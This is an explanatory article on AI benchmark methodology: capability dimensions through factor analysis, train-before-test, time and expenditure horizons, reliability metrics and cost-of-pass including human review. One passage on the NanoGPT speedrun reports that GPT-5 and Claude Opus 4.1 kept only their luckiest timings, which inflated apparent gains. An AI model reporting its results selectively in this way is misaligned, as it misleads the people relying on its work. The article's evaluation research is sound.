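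A high rank correlation is therefore weak support for any figure that uses distances. Zhu's capability estimates also have a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models, but almost any competent measure would rank the models similarly. When the suspect benchmarks are excluded, prices fall by an estimated 0.34 to 0.38 log points a year, still about five times the matched-model rate. This supports the claim that prices are falling faster than the usual method shows, but doesn't establish how much faster.

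The price per token may also be the wrong measure for a buyer who wants finished work. If the price per token halves but a model uses three times as many tokens, each task costs 50% more. The first version of the paper concluded that the price per completed task had stopped falling, but Zhu has withdrawn that result. Three methods of calculating the trend, each covering a different period, now give annual changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48 log points, and all three intervals include zero.

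The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once for each model, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months as well. About two-thirds of the per-task observations rely on a count made after the month they describe. Finding out whether finished work is getting cheaper would require measuring token use every month.

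## Is one number enough, or does capability have several dimensions?

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single capability score. This works well if models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything else, but badly if capability has several dimensions, meaning skills in which models can differ independently. Researchers have mostly looked for such skills with factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for human test scores.

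### How factor analysis works

Suppose that many models take two mathematics tests and two programming tests, and that their scores correlate as follows. (Refactoring means tidying code without changing what it does.)

| | Algebra | Geometry | Debugging | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Geometry | 0.81 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Debugging | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.81 |
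| Refactoring | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, so one general ability might lie behind all four tests. In the simplest factor model, each score (measured in standard deviations from the average) is:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is the unobserved ability, the loading is how strongly the test depends on it, and the remainder covers luck and anything specific to that test. With one factor, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. The algebra–geometry correlation times the debugging–refactoring correlation would then equal the algebra–debugging correlation times the geometry–refactoring correlation, because both products contain the same four loadings. The first product is 0.66 and the second is 0.29, so one factor can't explain the table. Two factors, one for mathematics and one for programming, can explain it if every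 loading is 0.9 and the factors correlate at 0.67. Two tests of the same subject then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and tests of different subjects at 0.9 × 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.54.

Real data never fit this neatly, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding factors. Most rules use the table's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in scores one weighted combination of the tests explains, in units of a single test's variation. Here they are 2.89, 0.73, 0.19 and 0.19. Kaiser's rule keeps only factors with an eigenvalue above 1, which leaves one, although two factors produced the table. Parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those from a same-sized table of random numbers, also keeps one. The Bayesian information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against a penalty for each extra parameter, would favour two factors if the sample included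 enough AI models.

Dropping the second factor makes refactoring scores harder to predict. The average of the other three tests explains 53% of the variation in those scores, while mathematics and debugging, used as separate predictors, explain 67%.

### How many factors researchers have found

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews the early attempts to find separate dimensions of capability. In the first, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors from 29 models and named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The fit was poor by psychologists' standards, as the team had expected with so few models. Comprehension, the largest factor, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count.

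In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a theory of human abilities to assign each of twelve tests to a skill, such as fluid reasoning or quantitative knowledge. This structure didn't fit the results from 591 models acceptably. They got an acceptable fit with a general factor behind every test, plus a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The tests had an average correlation of 0.73 with each other, and the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with parameter count.

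In *Observational scaling laws and the predictability of language model performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) focused more on forecasting. They used principal components, the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models. Unlike a factor, a principal component also includes variation specific to individual tests. For 77 models and seven benchmarks, the first component explained about 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. Using scores from weaker models, the team predicted stronger models' performance on complex tasks more accurately than they could with training compute or parameter counts.

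According to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. They used Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and a threshold for the total variation explained. A set of 44 tests can reveal more factors than a set of twelve, but it can also produce more spurious ones. With only 60 models, even random scores on 44 tests would produce many eigenvalues above 1. The number of factors can depend as much on the rule as on the data. On Zhu's own scores, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis both give one factor, while the Bayesian information criterion gives four.

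### Adjusting for model size

Kearns suspected that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for model size. He collected the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sections of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, the variation that the sections share. Parameter count explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When he subtracted the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between sections fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

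His alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence each skill directly:

skill = w × log(parameters) + remainder

Each score is a weighted sum of skills, with a weight w that differs by skill, plus an error for each test. Kearns also converted the scores with an S-curve, which stretches differences near the floor and the ceiling. In the resulting model, the three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, so no single factor dominates.

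However, size had little to do with that change. Kearns also fitted a version with the converted scores but without parameter count, and the dominant factor still broke up, with the three main factors explaining 41%, 37% and 14%. In the full model, which includes parameter count, all three factors still correlate with size. Including size improved the criteria that weigh fit against complexity but slightly worsened the usual measures of fit alone.

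To test prediction, Kearns hid one section at a time and estimated each AI model's skills from the other 18. He used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those skills related to scores on the hidden section, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 sections, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the gap between the two came from one section, on working out sequences of events. All 19 sections were multiple-choice puzzles from the same collection, so the test was easier than predicting a new kind of benchmark.

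A factor linked to size also isn't obviously an illusion, though Kearns concludes that it is. Larger models may be better at most things, and about half of the variation in his dominant factor was unrelated to parameter count. Someone choosing a model has no reason to subtract the part of its ability that comes from being large. Adjusting for size is useful for the narrower question of whether skills still correlate among models of the same size. The remaining correlation of 0.48 suggests that they do, moderately.

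### Adjusting for release date

Developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Newer models are better at most things, and this alone can make unrelated skills look connected. In the example above, suppose that every test has a correlation of 0.7 with release date. With the date trend removed, a correlation r becomes:

(r − 0.7²)/(1 − 0.7²)

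The correlations within each subject fall from 0.81 to 0.63, but those between mathematics and programming fall much further, from 0.54 to 0.10. The two largest eigenvalues are now 1.82 and 1.43, so Kaiser's rule gives two factors instead of one.

Zhu asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or jobs with several steps and tools, measure anything that ordinary tests miss. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard had enough scores for 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve were economic, including a set of banking tasks and GDPval, in which judges compare pieces of professional work.

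Zhu set four hypotheses and the thresholds for accepting them before starting. The first was that one factor would dominate. It did, accounting for 74.5% of the common variance when the analysis extracted three factors. Release date explained about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505).

The second hypothesis also required the factor's share to fall by at least 15 points after the adjustment for date. The estimated drop was 14.9 points, to 59.6%. The narrow miss matters less than the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data don't establish that the share fell. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. The adjusted figure describes how much the tests have in common among models of the same age. It isn't a corrected estimate of how general capability is, because the date trend also contains real progress.

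The third hypothesis, that the economic benchmarks would form their own factor, failed. Even after the adjustment, parallel analysis supported only one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, each of the four economic benchmarks had its highest loading on the same factor. But AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, had a loading of 0.69 on that factor, higher than the loadings of two of the economic benchmarks, so the factor is hard to interpret as skill at paid work.

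### Prediction with several factors

To test the fourth hypothesis, which was about prediction, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and summarised the other eleven benchmarks in two ways, as a plain average and as three factors. Zhu then used each summary to predict the hidden scores of models left out of the fitting. The average explained 77.1% of the variation and the three factors 80.8%. With the three factors, the typical error was about 9% lower, falling from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations. The gain is small but statistically clear for the four economic benchmarks as a group, and for three of them separately.

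This is consistent with the failure to find a separate factor, because a factor can be too weak to pass a retention rule and still improve a forecast, as the programming factor did in the four-test example. In Zhu's data, the second eigenvalue was 0.91 before the date adjustment, below the 1.57 required by parallel analysis.

The gain depends on the prediction method. It appeared with ridge regression and elastic net, which predict a score from a weighted sum. Using factors made predictions worse on all four benchmarks with random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many branching yes-or-no rules. The squared error rose by 0.23 and 0.18, several times the gain of 0.037 under ridge regression. Zhu relies on the linear methods because they were more accurate with either summary and because 96 examples are very few for branching rules. This is reasonable, but the original plan hadn't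 specified a method.

Under ridge regression, the factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks by slightly more, 0.048 on average. This is modest evidence that the whole set of tests has more than one dimension, but no evidence that economic work is one of them. Someone comparing models from different years loses little by using a single index. The date trend doesn't separate models released at about the same time, so their individual scores deserve more attention.

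### When people take the same tests

A single scale fits test scores much less well when it has to cover humans as well as models. Most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single ranking can reproduce both results.

In September 2026, a group of researchers extended the ECI's method to four skills and added nine levels of human test-taker, from average people to committees of experts. The expected score on a benchmark is:

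c + (1 − c)σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θs are the test-taker's four skills, the a's are how much the benchmark depends on each, d is its difficulty, c is the score from guessing, and σ is the S-curve from the ECI. The researchers chose a name for each skill by looking at which benchmarks depended on it most.

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
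| Fluid intelligence | Visual and abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science, advanced mathematics | Above every human level |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and freelance work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and general-knowledge tests | Unknown, as no current model has taken them |

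The models' lead in science partly reflects how broad the tests are. On one set of chemistry questions, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%, but few chemists know every branch of their subject. Answering such questions also isn't the same as doing research.

The fit also needs strong assumptions, because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. The method has to estimate four skills for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. At first, repeated runs on the same data found different sets of skills. The researchers then required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and committees at least as good as their members. They also assumed that each release in a family of models would probably improve on the one before, unless the scores indicated otherwise. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four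 skills, but runs with three skills instead of four still disagreed.

Even then, four of the ten runs place the human levels differently from the other six. In those four, the best models are still below average people on fluid intelligence but about to pass every human level on agentic capabilities. Both groups of runs fit the scores equally well, so the comparison with people is less certain than the table suggests. The four-skill version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-skill version, which is better evidence for several dimensions than for these particular four. If a new release has few scores, its estimated improvement may come mostly from the assumption about model families.

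### Can a strong skill make up for a weak one?

The formula adds the skills together, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. A different formula would calculate a chance of success for each skill separately and multiply the results. Suppose a benchmark uses two skills equally and has a difficulty of zero. A specialist has skill levels of 3 and −1, and an all-rounder has 1 and 1.

| | First skill | Second skill | Score by sum (%) | Score by product (%) |
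|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 3 | −1 | 88 | 26 |
| All-rounder | 1 | 1 | 88 | 53 |

Under the product formula, the specialist can't do better than its 27% chance on the weaker skill, however good it becomes at the other. The product formula better describes a job whose steps must all succeed, such as finding a bug in a program and then using the command line to install the fix. If there is more than one way to do the job, as when a model might either recall a result or work it out, the sum is a better description.

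When the researchers fitted the product formula to their data, the fit did not converge. A mixture of the two formulas converged only under heavy constraints, and it made worse predictions than the sum. These results don't establish that skills usually compensate for each other, because the data are very sparse and each score is an average over many tasks. If half of a benchmark's tasks need only the first skill and the rest need only the second, the total score behaves like a sum even though no single task allows compensation. Determining whether skills compensate for each other would require results for individual tasks.

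Weighted averages and ordinary factor models also add skills together, so they can give the same score to a specialist in one skill and an all-rounder competent in two, even when only the all-rounder could finish a job that needs both.

### Uneven preparation

Two benchmarks can also rank models differently because some developers prepared their models for one of them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines this practice, in which developers include data relevant to a type of task in a model's training. Unlike contamination, it doesn't expose the model to the test questions, and the paper doesn't regard it as malpractice. To correct for it, the paper proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, most cases of "emergence", in which an ability seems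 to appear suddenly in larger models, disappeared.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) then applied the remedy on a larger scale in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 open models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after.

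Before the training, even two tests of the same subject could rank models differently. The two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of only 0.55, barely above the average for all pairs, and training raised it to 0.84. Afterwards, a single principal component explained 86% of the variation in all the scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions in ordinary scores may reflect differences in how well models were prepared for particular tasks.

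This result seriously challenges the studies that count factors, but the sample behind it favours a single dimension. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold difference, so size could determine much of their ranking once they were all prepared equally. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and none involved long work with tools. Leading models are closer to each other in ability, and outsiders usually can't give them all the same training.

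The result also depends on the training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on four datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. Their own method needs no separate training set. The model first practises on one question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. Because training on the test questions could give a model an unfair advantage, they also trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, with almost the same results.

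With this method, Wang and Heckel compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other developers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, those versions led by an average of 27 points, but nearly all of that lead disappeared after every model received the same preparation. A version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's much stronger R1 model still kept an advantage.

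A score measured after giving every model the same training estimates what a model could do once adapted, which is useful to a firm that plans to fine-tune a model on its own work. One overall ranking may be enough for that firm. A firm that uses the model as sold also depends on how the developer prepared it. If that preparation made the model better at coding than at law, the difference will affect the firm's programmers and lawyers.

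## How should cost, reliability and human checking be counted?

A firm can't predict the cost of finished work just from knowing which skills a model has. The firm pays for every attempt, including the failures, and often pays a person to find out which attempts failed. A model that costs more per attempt can therefore be cheaper to use if it fails less often.

### A score for every budget

In a note on measures of agent ability, METR represents an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) as a curve s(x), where x is the number of dollars, tokens or hours used and s is the resulting score. Researchers call the rise in score from extra computation during the task *test-time scaling*.

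Testers can summarise such a curve in several ways, and which model looks better can depend on the choice. The table compares Kestrel and Plover, the two imaginary models from earlier, assuming that each score rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

| Measure | Kestrel | Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Score at 1 million tokens (%) | 35 | 56 |
| Score at 10 million tokens (%) | 70 | 67 |
| Tokens needed for a score of 60% (millions) | 5.2 | 2.3 |
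| Tokens needed for a score of 68% (millions) | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| Points gained per tenfold increase in budget | 35 | 11 |

Most testers report the score at a fixed budget. This works well if the curves have levelled off there. If they are still rising, the choice of budget can determine which system scores highest, as it does here, where the leader changes at 7.5 million tokens. Some testers raise the budget until scores stop improving, but some scores keep rising. METR cites AlphaCode, a programming system that solved almost no problems on its first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

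The expenditure needed to reach a fixed score is a useful measure for a buyer who has a definite standard to meet, and economists use it to track how quickly AI gets cheaper. It has no finite value for a model that never reaches the target. Plover's figure of 12.3 million tokens is an extrapolation, because nobody tested Plover beyond 10 million.

The returns to expenditure describe how quickly the score rises with spending. If every tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points, that number is enough to describe the returns. If every 1% increase in spending raises the score by the same percentage, that percentage is an elasticity, which economists also use to describe the returns to human research. Some curves fit neither pattern. The returns also don't show how high the score is. Kestrel gains three times as much as Plover from a larger budget partly because it starts with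 such a low score.

### Do newer models save money or do more?

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether new models simply do the old tasks with fewer tokens, in which case the cost of reaching a fixed score would capture most of the progress. On six benchmarks, they split the improvement between generations into reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solves such a task.

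Reach increased on all six benchmarks, often most on the harder tasks. Reliability increased on all except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The overall pattern was the same when the team compared efficiency only on tasks that every model could solve. They checked this because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, so the full comparison could be unfair to them.

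Newer models therefore improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more often. A measure of falling cost misses much of this, because a task that no earlier model could solve has no earlier cost to compare with. However, the FrontierMath result rests on only twelve tasks, and token counts don't translate directly into dollar costs.

Scores under typical token limits also understated what the models could do. Raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million on FrontierMath added about 12 points on average, as did raising it from 64,000 to 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam. These gains varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, where testers already allow several million tokens, a higher limit added little more than a point at most.

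### Human working time as a yardstick

A score of 70% means little to someone who doesn't know the test. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, replaced it with a length of human work, which became METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task and fits an S-curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β[log h − log t])

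Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. It is measured in human time, and the model may take much less. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the original tasks as software and research work that takes people between one second and 16 hours.

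Pass-or-fail scoring discards information about near misses. A continuous version of the horizon compares the model's score with a person's score over time, so a model that matches a person's score after six hours of work gets a six-hour horizon. This gives more precise results from the same number of runs, but METR would need to measure human performance at many points during each task instead of one.

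*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that leading models had reached in 2025. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon, even unintentionally, by training on a few of them. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether hours can measure every kind of difficulty, such as the difficulty of discovering the laws of electromagnetism. That doubt is a good reason not to treat a horizon on software tasks as a measure of general ability, but it matters less to someone who wants a model to write software.

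### The expenditure horizon

The time horizon doesn't specify how much the model may spend, so a manager can't use it to decide when to stop paying for an agent and hire a person. Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) propose a measure for this decision, the *expenditure horizon*, which applies to problems where the aim is to improve a number as far as possible. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would make the same progress. The agent is better value than the person up to that budget, but not beyond it.

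They tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to cut the time needed to train a small language model. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which the team rounded to $2,500. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for its first $500, reaches 1.2% after spending $3,000, and then finds nothing more. A person with $3,000 would also gain 1.2%, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000.

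A sensible manager would stop this agent much earlier. When it has spent $500, it has done work that would cost $2,500 in human labour, a saving of $2,000. By the time it has spent $3,000, the saving has disappeared. METR lists the largest saving as a separate measure. This measure is closer to the agent's economic value but harder to estimate.

In six long runs by real agents, the horizons were between $0 and $3,000. The apparent improvements by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when the team timed their final programs again, because the agents had kept only the luckiest timings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have missed most of the spending.

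The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* compares these horizons with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest, and notes that METR had not tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The method is more useful than the dollar figures, which also depend on a rough estimate of human costs. If a 1% improvement actually costs $5,000 in labour, the imaginary agent's horizon doubles to $6,000, though its improvement is still 1.2%. METR expects the comparison between agents to hold despite errors of this kind.

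The measure has no finite value if agents beat people at every budget, and it is unstable if the two curves run almost parallel. The ratio of human cost to agent cost for the same result still works when agents are always ahead. Neither measure covers people and agents working together unless somebody tests the combination.

### How often must it work?

A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. David Rein of METR discusses the 50% figure in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026).

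If every task were a series of independent steps, each with the same chance of error, the 80% horizon would be 32% (log 0.8/log 0.5) of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The actual figure is much lower, which suggests that the model failed some fairly short tasks and succeeded at some long ones, so length is only part of what makes a task hard. Extending METR's curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 7 seconds, but that figure has no practical use because it depends so heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and on any faulty tasks.

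Another way to measure reliability is to repeat each task. If a customer-service agent handles a request correctly 90% of the time, it will succeed in all of eight attempts only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Researchers call the chance of succeeding in all k attempts pass^k, and the chance of succeeding at least once pass@k. For an agent that succeeds half the time, pass^8 is 0.4% and pass@8 is 99.6%. Pass@k makes sense when a programmer has tests that can pick out a working solution, but pass^k is the better measure for a service that has to work for every customer.

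An average score isn't enough to calculate either measure. One agent with an average of 90% might always solve nine tasks out of ten and never solve the tenth, which gives it a pass^8 of 90%. Another might have a 90% chance of solving each task, which gives it a pass^8 of 43%. The first agent is easier to manage because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

Long tasks have the same problem within a single attempt. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of a job with 100 independent steps, which an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes without an error only 36.6% of the time. At 95% per step, it almost never does. If the agent's success rate per step is p, a person must check every log R/log p steps to keep the chance of success between checks above a target R. For a target of 90%, that is every 10 steps if p is 99%, and every 105 if p is 99.9%.

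The paper assumes that each additional "nine" of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes about the same engineering effort, an observation from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It concludes that checking becomes less frequent only slowly as agents improve. But by its own formula, each additional nine allows about ten times as many steps between checks, so if every nine takes the same effort, the need for checking should fall quickly.

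Reliability can also be measured in nines, calculated as −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate. A success rate of 90% is one nine and 99% is two. Going from 40% to 45% adds only 0.04 nines, while going from 95% to 99.5% adds a whole nine. This scale may better reflect the value of an improvement when errors have serious consequences. High values are hard to measure. A tester needs about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If an exam's answer key is wrong on 2% of questions, a perfect test-taker would score only 1.7 nines.

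Whether reliability should be measured in nines depends on the user. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software engineers. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants it to be right each time. The other wants the model to complete the longest task it can at a tolerable error rate. Suppose a cheap model errs on 1% of steps and an expensive one on 0.1%, and both later become ten times more reliable.

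| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Success over 20 steps, now (%) | 82 | 98 |
| Success over 20 steps, later (%) | 98 | 99.8 |
| Steps at 50% success, now | 69 | 693 |
| Steps at 50% success, later | 693 | 6,931 |

The expensive model's advantage shrinks from 16 points to 2 for the engineer who checks every 20 steps, but grows from about 620 steps to more than 6,200 for the one who wants long tasks. Fogelson and colleagues argue that if models trained on growing budgets and models trained on fixed ones both keep improving, a score with a ceiling cannot show a lasting gap between them. When cheap models appear to be catching up, the choice of scale may therefore be the reason. This argument concerns the long run, and the gap on such a score can widen for years before it closes.

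### Consistency without success

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), measured reliability separately from accuracy. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, then changed the conditions by rewording the instructions, renaming data fields and making tools fail.

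Twelve metrics cover four areas: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety. The overall score is a plain average of the first three. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a high average.

Accuracy rose over two years of model releases, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but merely rewording the instructions made many of them perform worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

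This seems to contradict McFadyen and colleagues, who found reliability rising on five of six benchmarks, but the two groups define reliability differently. McFadyen's team counts successes on tasks within a model's reach. The Princeton team measures consistent outcomes as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that goes from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time has improved, but its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.

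Part of the slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found may therefore come from models starting to solve harder tasks some of the time. That can't explain the sensitivity to wording, which they measured separately. Their results also come from only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. For a buyer, the two definitions are complementary, since pass^k shows whether the work will get done every time and the consistency score shows whether the buyer can tell in advance which tasks will fail.

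### The price of a correct result

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine cost and reliability in one figure:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt/success rate

The average cost of a correct result is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so each correct result costs twice as much as an attempt. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it includes only the cost of running the model, although in practice somebody also has to recognise the correct result. Suppose model A costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time, while model B costs $6 and succeeds 90% of the time. Before checking is included, a correct result costs $4 with model A and about $6.67 with model B.

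| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per correct result, with free checking | $4.00 | $6.67 |
| Cost per correct result, with a $10 check of every attempt | $24.00 | $17.78 |

If checking is free, A is cheaper per success. If each check costs $10, an attempt costs $12 with A and $16 with B, but B is cheaper per success because it succeeds more often. The two are equal when a check costs $3. A programmer with automatic tests would choose A, and a firm that pays a lawyer to read every draft would choose B.

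The success rate must be measured for each problem, not averaged over the whole benchmark. Suppose A's 50% comes from two equally common kinds of problem, an easy kind that it solves 90% of the time and a hard kind that it solves 10% of the time. At $2 per attempt with free checking, a correct result costs $2.22 for the easy kind and $20 for the hard kind. The average is $11.11, not the $4 implied by a 50% success rate. If a human expert charges $15 per problem, using A for the easy kind and the expert for the hard kind lowers the average to $8.61. Erol and colleagues call the cost of using the cheapest option for each problem the frontier cost-of-pass.

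In their data, which cover models from 2024 and early 2025, the best choice of model depended on the task. When a human expert was available as the alternative, each competition mathematics problem cost $2.85 with OpenAI's o1 and $14.01 with GPT-4o. For adding two-digit numbers, o1 cost about eight times as much as GPT-4o. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the expense.

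Checking matters just as much when a tester splits a budget across several attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget. On HealthBench, the average result rose from 50% to 78%, but the higher figure counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs solves it. A doctor who had to read all ten answers to find the good one would probably not consider that an improvement.

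A user can also skip the check and accept some wrong results. If an undetected error costs $50 in total, using B unchecked costs $6 plus a 10% chance of losing $50, or $11 on average, compared with $17.78 for a checked result. Checking B is cheaper only if an error costs more than about $118. If an agent can flag the results most likely to be wrong, a person can check only those. Suppose it makes 10 errors in 100 tasks and flags 20 results, including 9 of the errors. Checking those 20 costs $200, instead of $1,000 for all 100, and misses one error. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' ability to separate their successes from their failures had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

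### Review and rework

For OpenAI's professional-work benchmark, GDPval, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated that an expert needs 404 minutes for an average task, at a cost H of $361. Another expert needs 109 minutes to review a model's work, at a cost R of $86. Running the model costs M, and its win rate w is the share of comparisons in which experts prefer its work to a human professional's.

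The simplest comparison, H/M, ignores both quality and review. A second calculation assumes that the expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

saving = H/(M + R + (1 − w)H)

If the expert keeps trying the model until it succeeds, the saving is H/((M + R)/w), the human cost divided by a cost-of-pass that includes review.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Without review | One try | Repeated tries |
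|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1 | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2 | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0 | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-5 costs less than a dollar per task, so it looks 474 times cheaper than an expert. Counting review and rework, it cuts costs by a factor of only 1.18, and GPT-4o costs more than doing the work by hand. Since running the models costs almost nothing, the break-even win rate for both methods is about 24%, the cost of review divided by the cost of the expert doing the task (R/H). Even a model that always won could cut costs by no more than a factor of 4.2 unless review became cheaper. Improving a model that already wins most of the time may therefore save less than making its work easier to check.

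Some of the assumptions disadvantage the models. A result counts as a failure unless experts prefer it to the professional's, yet the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing work was "acceptable but subpar". Few firms would redo an acceptable report from scratch. The calculation also leaves out the cost of reviewing human work and assumes that repeated tries don't benefit from better instructions.

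Other assumptions are generous to the models. Experts judged roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, but the formula includes no extra cost for them. It also leaves out mistakes in the review, although human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the formulas will stay useful longer than the savings in the table. For example, trying a model with a win rate of 80% once would reduce costs by a factor of about 2.3.

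### Can one adjusted score serve everyone?

Every adjustment here needs a price for tokens, a reviewer's time or an undetected mistake, and these prices differ between users. METR describes how to build them into an expenditure-adjusted score, which subtracts the cost of the best budget from the value of the result. Suppose Kestrel and Plover both cost $1 per million tokens, and a buyer can choose a budget of 1 million or 10 million tokens. A buyer who values each percentage point of success at 10 cents a task does best with Plover on the small budget. If each point is worth $1, Kestrel on the large budget is the better choice, with a score of $60 against $57 for Plover.

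A publisher who reports only one such score is also deciding what buyers should value. METR's note therefore doesn't recommend a measure for each situation. Rabanser and colleagues give their three areas equal weight but tell users to look at the separate metrics, since a bank may want an agent to take the same steps every time and a novelist may not. These are convincing objections to a universal adjusted score, but they aren't a reason for a particular buyer to go back to the raw score, which in effect counts tokens, reviews and mistakes as free.

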